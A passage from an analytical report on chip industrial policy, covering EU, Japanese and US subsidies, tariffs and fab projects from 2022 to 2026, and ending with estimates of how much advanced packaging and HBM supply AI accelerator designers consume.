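The Commission thus manages about 5 percent of the total. It can't tell governments which plants to support, but it can block their subsidies, because EU law forbids most state aid without its approval. For chip plants, approval depends largely on whether the plant is the first of its kind in Europe. The plant must offer something that no other plant in the EU offers or has firmly committed to offer, such as a newer node, a different material or lower energy use. The technology can already be in use outside the EU. TSMC has made 16 nm chips in Taiwan since 2015, but its German plant qualified because no foundry in the EU offered that kind of process.

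The government first agrees on a sum with the company and notifies the Commission. The Commission then checks that the company would not build the plant in Europe without help, and limits the aid to the funding gap:

$$\text{funding gap} = \sum_t \frac{\text{costs}_t - \text{revenues}_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

Here t is the year and r is the return that investors require. If a plant costs €10 billion and its later profits are worth €6 billion today, the government may pay up to €4 billion. The calculation relies on the company's forecasts, so the Commission usually requires the company to return part of the aid if profits turn out much higher than forecast.

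By late 2025, the Commission had approved aid for 11 projects with more than €32 billion in public and private investment, according to Lotito. A year later it had made more than 20 such decisions, but the total was only slightly above €33 billion, according to the European Commission's *Commission marks more than 20 investments to boost semiconductor supply*. The newer projects must therefore be small, unless the two counts cover different things. The Commission also gives a figure of €52 billion for factories, which probably includes plants outside the first-of-a-kind scheme.

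### The auditors' forecast

In April 2025, the European Court of Auditors reported that the EU's share was 9.8 percent in 2022. It expected the share to reach only 11.7 percent in 2030, a figure from the Commission's own July 2024 forecast. Annemie Turtelboom, who led the audit, called the 20 percent target "essentially aspirational", according to Evertiq's *Europe's semiconductor target appears out of reach* (2025). Chipmakers and national officials had told the auditors much the same.

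The auditors blamed part of the problem on haste. The Commission had prepared the Act without a full impact assessment or a full evaluation of its 2013 chip strategy, which had also aimed to reverse the decline in Europe's share. European capacity grew by 63 percent between 2012 and 2022, but capacity elsewhere grew faster. The Act has no measurable goals for new plants, and none of the plans from the countries the auditors visited stated a national contribution to the 20 percent target.

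Later estimates are no better. Lotito cites modeling for the Commission's evaluation in which European capacity grows by 38 percent by 2030 but stays at about 8 percent of the world total. The Commission's June 2026 progress report put the EU at 9 percent of the global chip market, according to Digital Watch's *EU's 2026 State of the Digital Decade report highlights progress* (2026).

Pierre Chastanet, the Commission official in charge of microelectronics, argues that the Act at least stopped the decline, because Europe kept its share of a market that had doubled (Science|Business' *Chips Act 2.0 hits right notes*). Investment rose to about five times its earlier level, but most of the subsidized plants have yet to open, so they can't have kept the share steady so far.

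### Magdeburg, Dresden and the other plants

| Location | Companies | Product | Public aid | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magdeburg, Germany | Intel | leading-edge logic | €9.9 billion promised | canceled in July 2025 |
| Dresden, Germany | TSMC with Bosch, Infineon and NXP | logic at 28/22 and 16/12 nm | €5 billion | production planned by the end of 2027 |
| Dresden, Germany | Infineon | power and analog chips | €0.9 billion | production due to start in 2026 |
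| Crolles, France | STMicroelectronics and GlobalFoundries | logic down to 18 nm | €2.9 billion | GlobalFoundries put its part on hold |
| Catania, Italy | STMicroelectronics | silicon carbide power chips | €2 billion | full capacity planned for 2033 |
| Novara, Italy | Silicon Box of Singapore | advanced packaging | €1.3 billion | not yet in production |

Magdeburg was the only one of these meant to make leading-edge chips. Intel announced it in March 2022 and raised the planned investment to €30 billion a year later, when the German government increased its subsidy offer. Intel postponed the project by two years in September 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said that the company had invested too much, too soon, without enough demand. Intel's own processors no longer needed so many new fabs, and few outside customers had signed up to fill them.

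Intel's planned spending on the cancelled site nearly equaled the total investment in all the first-of-a-kind plants that the Commission has approved. The auditors had warned three months earlier that when a few companies receive most of the money, a single cancellation can disrupt the whole plan.

The TSMC-led plant in Dresden has better prospects because its three European shareholders are also likely customers. Bosch, Infineon and NXP each own 10 percent and sell chips to machine builders and to carmakers, which faced a chip shortage in 2021. TSMC plans a capacity of 40,000 wafers a month.

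None of these plants will make processors for AI accelerators, which need nodes of about 5 nm or below. Infineon's power chips go into the power supplies of AI data centers, and a packaging plant like the one in Novara could in principle assemble accelerators from imported parts. Intel's Irish site has used EUV machines since 2023 and is the most advanced in Europe, but it makes general-purpose processors.

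### The second Chips Act

The Commission proposed a replacement for the Act on June 3, 2026. It would extend the first-of-a-kind scheme to chip design, materials, equipment and circuit boards, speed up building permits, and try to increase demand, for example by letting public buyers weigh security of supply as well as price. It would also let the EU support large cross-border projects directly, whereas the first Act left support for factories to national governments.

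The most expensive project would be Europe's first plant to combine leading-edge production with 3D packaging, partly for AI chips. TechInsights' *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) gives its cost as €30 billion, its process node as 3 nm, and the overall investment goal as €120 billion by 2035. The €120 billion combines public and private money (Van Gerven, *EU Chips Act 2.0 draft drops front-end manufacturing priority*, 2026). So far, the proposal commits almost none of it. Apart from staff, its main new expense is about €70 million for a platform where companies can share supply data. The rest depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments are still negotiating. In November 2026, ESIA's *Multiannual Financial Framework 2028-2034* (2026) called for part of that budget to be reserved for chip projects.

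In late 2026 the proposal was with the European Parliament's industry committee, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026). Chastanet said in June that he expected negotiations to take 12 to 18 months, so the law is unlikely to pass before mid-2027.

The 20 percent target is still formally in place because it belongs to the Digital Decade Policy Programme, a separate decision that repealing the first Chips Act would not change. In its explanation of the new proposal, the Commission announces no new share target, writes that the law should help meet the existing one, and lists the EU's share of world production among the measures of success. But the 27 national governments had jointly called the target "unrealistic and too broad" in September 2025, and the industry group DigitalEurope (2026) wants a replacement. The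 Commission will review its Digital Decade targets in 2027, according to CADE (2026).

### Leading-edge fabs or existing strengths?

Supporters of a leading-edge fab worry mostly about dependence. Chastanet notes that data centers need processors, accelerators and memory, and that Europe barely designs or makes any of the three. The Commission also plans to triple the EU's data center capacity, which would make a cutoff more harmful. In January 2026, the European Parliament asked the Commission to put advanced AI chips at the center of the new Act.

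The main argument against the proposal is that European demand would not fill the fab. Amandine Reix, a French government official who otherwise welcomed the proposal, said at the same conference as Chastanet that she first wanted to see real European demand for an advanced foundry. Production estimates support her concern. The earlier rough calculation for Nvidia's Rubin gave enough dies for about 16 accelerators per wafer, so a fab with 40,000 wafers a month could make enough for about 7.8 million accelerators a year. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make about 5.9 million accelerators of all kinds in 2026. A full-sized European fab would therefore have to win orders from Nvidia, Apple or other American companies that already buy from TSMC.

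European designers could not take their place soon. Philippe Notton, who runs the French processor company SiPearl, says that Europe has less than 1 percent of the fabless market. He stands to gain from subsidies for designers, but foundries do need designs to manufacture. The Commission knows little about what European buyers want. Its survey of industrial users for the evaluation got seven responses.

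A European 3 nm fab would also start well behind TSMC. The Commission expects pilot production between 2030 and 2033, while TSMC began making 3 nm chips in volume at the end of 2022 and 2 nm chips in 2025. The European fab would still need HBM from elsewhere. It could supply a few essential users during a crisis, which may be worth paying for, but a smaller plant would be enough for that, though its chips would be expensive.

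People who want Europe to build on its existing strengths point to ASML, research institutes such as Imec in Belgium, and chips for cars and industry. The 27 governments included "indispensability" among their three aims, meaning that Europe should control steps that other countries can't do without. This could deter a government from cutting Europe off. But ASML is less independent than it looks, because part of its EUV technology comes from California, and the Dutch government restricted its exports to China largely because the US government asked. Having ASML also wouldn't give Europe the chips it needs to train AI models if Taiwan stopped delivering them.

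The case for older nodes is simpler. Carmakers ran out of these chips, and the auditors cite research that over 30 percent of the EU's imports of mainstream chips come from China. European companies already have the customers and the experience. More of this capacity would make car production less vulnerable to shortages but do almost nothing for AI compute, so the two camps are partly arguing about different risks. The Commission's proposal includes both aims. In January 2026, the Commission's internal review board objected that the proposal did not make clear how much independence the Commission wanted for which chips. The board cleared a revised version in March, but only with reservations.

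### Japan and the Kumamoto fabs

Japan began with more fabs than Europe but had also stopped making leading-edge logic chips. Before 2024, its most advanced logic fabs made chips at around 40 nm. In late 2021 its parliament changed the law so that the government could subsidize advanced chip plants, and set aside ¥617 billion for the subsidies. Recipients must keep producing for at least ten years and increase output when chips are scarce. The government has since promised more than ¥10 trillion (about €60 billion) for chips and AI by fiscal 2030, including loans and guarantees. That is more than the public money in the EU's package, although Japan's economy is less than a quarter the size of the EU's.

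TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, on the southern island of Kyushu, is a good comparison for Dresden. TSMC owns a majority of both plants, both make chips at 28/22 and 16/12 nm, and both have local shareholders that want the chips. In Japan, those shareholders are Sony, Denso and Toyota.

| | Kumamoto | Dresden |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC announces the plant | November 2021 | August 2023 |
| Construction begins | April 2022 | August 2024 |
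| Volume production | December 2024 | planned for the end of 2027 |
| Total time | 37 months | about 52 months |

Neither larger subsidies nor early customers explain the difference. Japan offered up to ¥476 billion, roughly 40 percent of the initial $8.6 billion investment, while Germany is paying about half the cost of the Dresden plant. Both plants had customers from the start.

About seven months of the 15-month difference came before construction. In Japan, a single ministry negotiated and approved the subsidy. In Germany, TSMC had to negotiate the subsidy with the government and then wait for the European Commission's approval, which came on the day of the groundbreaking ceremony. The Commission estimates that design and permits for advanced fabs take 7.5 months longer in the EU than in competing locations. If each year of delay adds 5 percent to a project's cost, those months add about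 €625 million to a €20 billion fab. Without the Commission's review of subsidies, however, EU countries could outbid one another for the same plant.

Construction accounts for the other eight months. Builders in Kumamoto worked around the clock. Kyushu already had many chip plants and suppliers, and Japanese companies make about half of the world's silicon wafers. TSMC was also building in Arizona and Taiwan, so it may have given Dresden lower priority.

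Kumamoto's second fab has been slower. TSMC announced it in February 2024, with up to ¥732 billion in aid, and planned to start production by the end of 2027. Construction began only in October 2025. In February 2026, TSMC told the government it wanted to make 3 nm chips there instead of the planned 6 nm chips. The change makes the original date unlikely, but it would give Japan a fab that could make accelerator processors.

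### Rapidus

Rapidus, founded in 2022, is trying to start production directly at 2 nm. It licensed its process from IBM, which has not run its own chip factories since 2015. Rapidus sent engineers to IBM's research center in New York State to learn the process. Construction in Chitose, on the northern island of Hokkaido, began in September 2023. The pilot line started in April 2025, and that July Rapidus showed its first working 2 nm transistors. It plans volume production in 2027.

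Public money allowed Rapidus to move this fast. Its eight founding shareholders, including Toyota, Sony and NTT, put in ¥7.3 billion. Companies have invested more since, but the government expects its own support to reach about ¥2.9 trillion by March 2028. Because the Japanese state carries most of the risk, Rapidus could start building without waiting for customers. In Magdeburg, most of the money at risk would have been Intel's own, so Intel could leave when its finances worsened.

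Taiwan's entry into chipmaking also began with a foreign license and public money, but RCA's process was far from the leading edge and competitors were less far ahead. IBM has shown that its 2 nm transistors work but has not mass-produced them at a good yield. Companies learn to do that mostly through their own production, and TSMC has been producing at 2 nm since 2025, with orders from the largest phone and computer companies. Rapidus hopes to attract customers with faster delivery of small orders. Tenstorrent, a North American AI chip designer, was one of the first to sign up, for a small accelerator.

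Japan is also subsidizing memory, with up to ¥500 billion for Micron's expansion in Hiroshima, where the company plans to make HBM. If these projects succeed, Japan could make both the processor and the memory of an accelerator by about 2030, when Europe's pilot plant would at best be starting up. Japan's share of capacity may still fall. The auditors reproduce an SIA and BCG forecast that it will drop from 18 percent in 2020 to 15 percent in 2030, because other countries are adding more wafer capacity, much of it at older nodes.

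## 2022 to 2026: American subsidies, tariffs and the Arizona factories

The United States began the 2020s with more advanced chipmaking than Europe or Japan, because Intel made many of its newest processors in Oregon and Arizona. But American companies relied on Taiwan for almost all their AI accelerators. In August 2022, Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided $52 billion for the chip industry, including $39 billion for factories. The act also created a 25 percent tax credit for investment in American chip factories.

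The Department of Commerce negotiated each grant individually and paid it in installments as the recipient reached agreed milestones. Recipients may not use the money to buy back their own shares. They also may not significantly expand advanced chipmaking in China for ten years, and the department can demand the whole grant back if they do. Companies that received more than $150 million also had to help their workers get child care and share with the government part of any profits far above their forecasts. By January 2025, the department had signed contracts for more than $30 billion. The table shows the four largest grants and two smaller ones that matter for accelerators.

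| Company | Grant (billion dollars) | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 7.9 | logic fabs in Arizona, Ohio and Oregon, packaging in New Mexico |
| TSMC | 6.6 | logic fabs in Arizona |
| Micron | 6.2 | DRAM fabs in Idaho and New York |
| Samsung | 4.7 | logic fabs in Texas |
| SK Hynix | 0.5 | HBM packaging in Indiana |
| Amkor | 0.4 | advanced packaging in Arizona |

For a large project, the tax credit is usually worth more than the grant. TSMC expected its first three Arizona fabs to cost $65 billion, so its grant covered about 10 percent. If all the spending qualified, the credit would add $16 billion. In July 2025, Congress raised the credit to 35 percent for plants that start operating in 2026 or later, but kept the rule that construction must begin by the end of 2026.

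### The forecast for 2032

In May 2024, SIA and BCG forecast that the American share of world wafer capacity would rise from 10 percent in 2022 to 14 percent in 2032. They estimated that it would have fallen to 8 percent without government action. They expected the American share for logic chips below 10 nm to rise from zero to 28 percent.

Gaining four percentage points takes a lot of building. SIA and BCG expected American capacity to grow by 203 percent, to about three times its 2022 level. If that is enough for only a 14 percent share, world capacity must grow by a factor of

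$$\frac{10\% \times 3.03}{14\%} \approx 2.2$$

Even an 8 percent share of that larger total would have meant about 70 percent more American capacity than in 2022.

The leading-edge forecast depends on which nodes count as leading-edge. Varas and colleagues' 2020 study put the United States' share of capacity at 10 nm and below at 28 percent. The newer study starts from zero because it counts only nodes below 10 nm. This excludes Intel's 10 nm fabs, although their chips were about as dense as TSMC's 7 nm chips. The forecast rise from zero to 28 percent therefore overstates the change.

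SIA represents companies that receive the subsidies, and the study urged governments to extend their support. Only the 14 percent projection can be checked, because the 8 percent assumes the Act never passed. The early signs are mixed. The Department of Commerce still put the American share of wafer fabrication at less than 10 percent in 2024. SIA and BCG also expected the United States to attract 28 percent of the world's capital spending on fabs between 2024 and 2032, compared with 9 percent at the earlier pace. But North America bought only about 8 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment in 2025, according to SEMI.

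Companies pay for a building before they fill it with machines, so the American share of equipment purchases should rise as the new fabs near completion. That share would have to stay high for years to make up for the slow start. Progress is clearer in advanced logic, where both TSMC and Intel now run fabs in Arizona at nodes below 10 nm.

### The government buys into Intel

In March 2025, President Trump asked Congress to repeal the CHIPS Act. Congress kept it, and his administration redirected some of the unpaid grants.

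In August 2025, the government acquired 433.3 million Intel shares at $20.47 each, a stake of just under 10 percent. It paid with $8.9 billion that Intel had already won but not yet received: $5.7 billion from the factory grant and $3.2 billion from a program for secure military chips. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It can buy another 5 percent at $20 a share, but only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its foundry business. This option makes selling the fabs less attractive to Intel.

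Intel got the factory money sooner and without most of the milestones, though the total was no more than the government had promised. This helped Intel, which was short of cash. The government gave up its main means of making sure that Intel builds the plants, in exchange for shares that gain value if Intel recovers.

Intel's recovery depends largely on attracting outside customers to its fabs. A month before the deal, it warned that it might stop developing 14A, its node after next, if no large outside customer signed up. Owning shares doesn't give the government chip orders to place with Intel, but the government can pressure companies that have them.

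### A tariff with a large exemption

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. On January 14, 2026, Trump used it to impose a 25 percent tariff on some advanced chips and products containing them. The tariff covers chips including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to Manufacturing Dive. *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026) exempts chips for American data centers, repairs, research, startups, public bodies, and consumer and industrial products.

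These exemptions cover almost every use in the United States. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes the tariff as applying to chips that are not intended for use there. In practice, these are mainly accelerators that Nvidia and AMD ship to China through the United States. Importers can normally reclaim the duty on goods they re-export, a refund called drawback, but the proclamation rules this out. The tariff therefore works much like a tax on exports to China. The US Constitution forbids export taxes, which may explain why the government taxes the chips as imports.

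Imports for American data centers are far larger. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports is now on*, reports that importers paid hardly any of this duty on the $143.2 billion worth of computer processing units that entered the country in the first half of 2026. At 25 percent, the duty would have been about $36 billion.

The data center exemption may not last. The Secretary of Commerce had to update the president on the market for data center chips by July 1, 2026, so that the president could decide whether to change the tariff. Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, found in late August that the department had not published this update. The proclamation also describes a second phase, with broader tariffs on chips, chipmaking equipment and products that contain chips, and relief for companies that invest in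 American production.

In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration was still working on this policy. According to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026), companies that produce in the United States would not pay tariffs, and those that don't should expect to. A cloud company planning a data center for 2028 therefore has to guess what its accelerators will cost.

The government's figures for American dependence on foreign chips vary. According to the proclamation, the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips and fully manufactures only about 10 percent of those it needs. EconoTimes' *Lutnick Says U.S. Chip Output Will Cover Half of Domestic Demand* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Lutnick said the domestic share was less than 2 percent when Trump took office and predicted that it would reach half. The 10 percent and 2 percent figures are too far apart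 to measure the same thing, so Lutnick may have meant only advanced chips.

### The agreement with Taiwan

The promised tariff relief matters most to Taiwan. On January 15, 2026, the unofficial embassies of the United States and Taiwan signed a memorandum on investment. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment* sets out the terms. Taiwanese companies will invest at least $250 billion in producing chips, energy and AI in the United States, and Taiwan will provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees for further investment. The United States capped its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15 percent and promised lower duties under any future chip tariff.

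A Taiwanese company that builds a chip plant in the United States could import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity duty-free during construction, and 1.5 times the new capacity once the plant is finished. For example, a company building a fab for 30,000 wafers a month could at first import the chips from 75,000 wafers a month. After the fab opened, the company could import 45,000 wafers' worth and make 30,000 in the United States, for the same total of 75,000.

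This could be a strong incentive. If the tariff were 25 percent and a 3 nm wafer were worth $20,000, each wafer of American capacity would save the company $7,500 in import duty. But the quota is worth nothing unless the United States imposes a tariff on chips or seems likely to, which gives Washington a reason to keep threatening tariffs.

Only part of the deal had taken effect by late May, according to NTD's *US Cuts Tariffs on Select Taiwan Goods, but Chip Question Remains Open* (2026). The United States had lowered its tariffs on Taiwanese car parts, wood products and aircraft components. The two governments were still negotiating which companies would get duty-free quotas for chips. A wider trade agreement they had signed on February 12 was not yet in force.

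The Supreme Court had also struck down Trump's emergency tariffs, though not those under Section 232. The administration is now preparing replacements under a different law, after investigating whether 16 major trading partners have too much industrial capacity (應, 2026, *美援引301條款牽動台美關稅 政院：對台美談判結果有信心*). Taiwan's government expects its rate to stay at 15 percent, according to the Thai news site RYT9.

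RegFollower reports that Lutnick's stated goal is to bring 40 percent of Taiwan's chip capacity to the United States. By the Semiconductor Industry Association's count for 2022, that would be about 7 percent of world capacity. It would raise the American share from 10 to about 17 percent, well above what the association expects for 2032.

### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC chose Arizona in May 2020, two years before Congress passed the CHIPS Act. It originally planned a single fab for $12 billion and has since raised the total four times, most recently in July 2026, to $265 billion. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits the agreement with Taiwan for the latest increase. In the same press release, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, cites demand from American customers.

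TSMC's grant equals only 2.5 percent of the planned $265 billion, so it can't explain most of the expansion. The tax credit, the threat of tariffs and the AI boom all became stronger at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The plan has no published end date, and its total is more than four times what TSMC expects to invest worldwide in 2026.

TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on December 4, 2026, four weeks before the tax credit's construction deadline. Trump told the audience that the investment had grown to $365 billion, but the company confirmed that it was still $265 billion, according to Focal News' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab as Trump Inflates Investment Figure* (2026).

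| Plant | Technology | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4 nm | volume production since late 2024 |
| Second fab | 3 nm | installing equipment, production planned for the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2 nm or newer | under construction, equipment due from September 2027 |
| Fourth fab | 2 nm or newer | early construction since spring 2026 |
| Fifth fab | 2 nm or newer | groundbreaking on December 4, 2026 |
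| First packaging plant | advanced packaging | early construction since spring 2026 |

The dates for the third fab's equipment come from *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). TSMC also plans a sixth fab, a second packaging plant and a research center, followed by several more plants. *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the eventual number of logic fabs at anywhere from six to more than ten, and reports that TSMC has set no date for 2 nm production in Arizona.

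The first fab took about four and a half years from announcement to volume production, compared with just over three in Kumamoto. In 2023, TSMC said it couldn't find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and it brought in technicians from Taiwan. The fab's yields are now comparable to Taiwan's, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. The second fab has gone more smoothly. TSMC has moved its start forward to the third quarter of 2027, 張 (2026) reports in *台积电法说会*. Even so, Arizona will begin making 3 nm chips almost five years after Taiwan did.

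TSMC describes the campus's output only as "tens of thousands" of wafers a month. In 2020, it planned 20,000 a month for the first fab. In 2022, it expected the first two fabs together to make more than 600,000 a year, or 50,000 a month. If the first fab can process 20,000 to 30,000 wafers a month, its capacity equals 6 to 8 percent of what all foundries produced in the 3 nm and 5 nm families (the latter includes 4 nm) in late 2025. That capacity is only 0.2 or 0.3 percent of the world total for chips of all kinds, so it hardly changes the overall share that SIA forecasts.

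Once the announced fabs are complete, about 30 percent of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and newer nodes will be in Arizona, according to the City of Phoenix. TSMC gave the same percentage in 2025, when it planned to invest $100 billion less there. Either the figure is out of date or TSMC is expanding just as fast in Taiwan. The second is plausible, because 張 reports that TSMC plans to build 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad. Taiwan's government also has security reasons for wanting the newest production to stay.

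### What an Arizona wafer costs

TSMC doesn't publish its costs by location, but its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, gives a rough idea. The margin was 67.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026, despite what TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) calls "dilution from our overseas fabs". The company expects this dilution to be two to three percentage points in the early years and three to four points later. The arithmetic behind it is

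$$d = w\,(m_T - m_O)$$

where d is the dilution, w is the overseas fabs' share of revenue, and $m_T$ and $m_O$ are the gross margins in Taiwan and overseas.

If the overseas fabs lower the overall margin by 2.5 points, Taiwan's margin is about 70 percent, and chips that sell for $100 cost about $30 to make there. If the overseas fabs bring in 10 percent of revenue, their margin is about 45 percent, and the same chips cost $55 to make. If they bring in 20 percent, the chips cost $42. Production abroad would thus cost 40 to 85 percent more than in Taiwan.

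This estimate is rough because it includes TSMC's fabs in Japan and China and the start-up costs of new plants. The real gap may also be larger, since Wei has said that wafer prices depend on where TSMC makes them (三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價* (2026)). If customers pay more for wafers from Arizona, the margin reflects only part of the extra cost.

The profits of TSMC's American subsidiary fell from NT$4.2 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to NT$41 million ($1.3 million) in the third, according to Taiwan News, and investors expected preparations for the second fab to keep them low. By July 2026, Chen reported that the first fab was adding to TSMC's profits.

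For accelerators, the cost difference is small relative to the selling price. A 3 nm wafer that sells for $20,000 would cost TSMC about $6,000 to make in Taiwan and $2,500 to $5,000 more abroad. At 16 accelerators per wafer, that adds roughly $160 to $310 to the cost of each accelerator, which sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

### From an Arizona wafer to an accelerator

At 20,000 wafers a month and the same rough count of 16 accelerators per wafer, the first Arizona fab could make enough chips for 3.8 million accelerators a year if it made nothing else. That is about two-thirds of the number Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. But the fab also makes chips for Apple, AMD and others, and it can't make the 3 nm processors in Nvidia's Rubin.

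TSMC has no advanced packaging plant in the United States, so the Blackwell processors it makes in Arizona still have to go to Taiwan for packaging. Flying the wafers there adds little to the cost because they are light and valuable. But the Arizona fab's output can't become finished accelerators without packaging lines in Taiwan.

TSMC confirmed in April 2026 that it had begun early construction of its first packaging plant in Arizona, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026) reports that both planned packaging plants should start operating by 2028. Amkor planned to open its own plant nearby at about the same time. The United States could therefore package some of its own accelerators from 2028, though probably only a small share at first.

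The HBM would still come from abroad. A photograph in *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism* (Ma, 2026) shows SK Hynix's Indiana plant under construction in August 2026. The company planned to start production there in the second half of 2028. The plant will stack and package memory dies from South Korea.

Micron's Idaho fab could reduce that dependence. Micron planned to start making DRAM wafers there in mid-2027 and later to package HBM in the United States. Its New York fabs won't produce chips until around 2030. Micron would need time to raise its yields and get the HBM approved, so an accelerator with an American-made processor and memory is unlikely before the end of the decade. Such an accelerator would probably still need Japanese film in its substrate.

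Intel already carries out more of the production steps in the United States than TSMC does. It makes processors at its newest node, 18A, in Arizona, and it opened an advanced packaging plant in New Mexico in 2024. Using Intel could therefore be the quickest way to package an accelerator in the United States, once Nvidia or AMD had redesigned the package.

Samsung's new fab in Taylor, Texas, is less useful for making data center accelerators. Samsung delayed it for lack of customers until Tesla agreed in July 2025 to buy $16.5 billion of chips, mostly for its cars and robots. If Samsung can make those chips with a good yield, other designers may consider the Texas fab for larger processors. 張 reports that TSMC is also looking at Texas for its next American site.

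### Higher costs and limited security

Stan cites a June 2026 estimate by the Computer and Communications Industry Association that ending the data center exemption would cost the American economy about $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. Companies would also cancel, delay or move abroad about $450 billion of planned capacity. The association's members include large cloud companies that would have to pay the tariff. But the tariff alone would be about $72 billion a year if imports continued at their early 2026 pace, so the $90 billion estimate is plausible.

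A broad tariff would also make American fabs more expensive if it covered their equipment. In McKinsey's model of a 28 nm fab in Taiwan, equipment makes up 35 percent of the cost of a wafer. A 25 percent tariff on all the equipment would raise the wafer's cost by almost 9 percent. American companies make much of the equipment, which would reduce the effect, but fabs would still have to import their EUV machines.

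This money buys limited security because so many other steps remain abroad. In its 2021 study with BCG, SIA counted at least 50 points in the supply chain where one region had more than 65 percent of the market. It also estimated that worldwide specialization saves $45 billion to $125 billion a year compared with fully localized supply chains. Chinese analysts quoted by Ma similarly argue that tariffs can do little to reshape such a global industry and will mostly raise costs. Ma's newspaper, Global Times, belongs to the Chinese state, which disputes American trade policy. But SIA also warns against self-sufficiency, even though it supports the subsidies.

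Supporters of the Arizona fabs can reply that the United States can benefit from having part of the supply chain without having all of it. Fabs take years to build and staff, so a government that waits for a crisis before building them won't get chips from them in time. In 2022 it was uncertain whether TSMC could reach Taiwanese yields in Arizona. TSMC has now shown that it can, which makes every later fab there less risky. A few hundred dollars more per accelerator is also a low price for a second source of processors.

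That reply works much better for subsidies than for tariffs. A 25 percent tariff on a $30,000 accelerator would cost the buyer $7,500, at least 24 times the estimated extra cost of making its processor abroad. Most of the duty would fall on the value of the design, memory and packaging rather than the wafer. As long as American plants can't replace Taiwanese packaging or Korean HBM, cloud companies would have to pay the tariff or build their data centers in another country.

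The grants to Amkor and SK Hynix, whose plants would fill the most obvious gaps in American accelerator production, total less than $0.9 billion, or about 2 percent of the $39 billion for factories. Congress wrote the Act before ChatGPT was released, when car chips were scarce and few people outside the industry had heard of CoWoS. Another few billion dollars for packaging and HBM would probably do more for the security of AI compute than the same amount for another logic fab, because Arizona's fabs already make processors that can't be turned into accelerators there.

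## 2023 to 2026: shortages of packaging and memory, and who gets the chips

Packaging and HBM, which received little of the CHIPS Act money, have limited the supply of accelerators for most of the period since 2023. Demand jumped after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. At the end of 2023, TSMC could still process only about 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month, each providing the interposers for multiple accelerators.

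### Working backward from finished accelerators

TSMC and the memory makers don't publish how much of their output each customer takes, so Epoch AI works backward from the finished chips. It first estimates how many accelerators Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon sold, using company revenue, average prices and analysts' reports. It then converts each model into the parts it needs. For packaging, the conversion is

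$$\text{CoWoS wafers} = \frac{\text{accelerators}}{\text{packages per wafer} \times \text{packaging yield}}$$

If 16 packages fit on a wafer and 95 percent of them work, a million accelerators need about 66,000 CoWoS wafers, roughly a tenth of TSMC's capacity in 2025. The formula for processor wafers also includes die yield. Epoch AI measures HBM in dollars by multiplying the gigabytes in each accelerator by the price per gigabyte.

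An accelerator sold in February contains parts made the year before. In its first estimate for 2025, Epoch AI assumed that TSMC makes the processor about 16 weeks before the accelerator ships and that the processor is packaged about 8 weeks before. It therefore compared the year's accelerators with the wafers TSMC made from about September 2024 to August 2025, and with packaging capacity from about November 2024 to October 2025. It also counted the chips and parts in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories, which had used up supply but not yet produced revenue.

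Epoch AI estimates total wafer supply by dividing TSMC's revenue from 3 nm and 5 nm wafers by estimated wafer prices and adding about a tenth for other foundries. It bases its HBM figure on Micron's public estimates of the HBM market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and its CoWoS figure on industry reports. Epoch AI later revised its method and published results by quarter.

| Component | Four designers' share of 2025 supply, first estimate | Revised estimate | Nvidia alone, revised |
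|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | over 90% | about 90% | 69% |
| CoWoS packaging | over 90% | about 87% | 59% |
| Logic at 3 and 5 nm | about 12% | about 10% | 7% |

Epoch AI's May 2026 announcement gives a third figure for CoWoS, 80 to 85 percent, for the months after March 2025, when TSMC had added capacity. The four companies had used 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025, which raises the average for the whole year to 87 percent.

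The rest of the gap comes from changes in the calculation. The first estimate compared the year's accelerators with supply over a period that began in late 2024, when TSMC had fewer packaging lines, so the total supply was only 580,000 to 625,000 wafers. The revised estimate uses calendar quarters, and its figures imply about 645,000 wafers for 2025. Epoch AI also changed how it treats inventories and shortened the lag for processors to 10 weeks, because TSMC reports revenue when it ships a finished wafer, not when it starts one.

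All these shares are estimates that depend on yields and prices the companies keep secret. TrendForce got similar results for HBM in 2025, with 68 percent for Nvidia and 95 percent for all four. But analysts in this industry draw on many of the same reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

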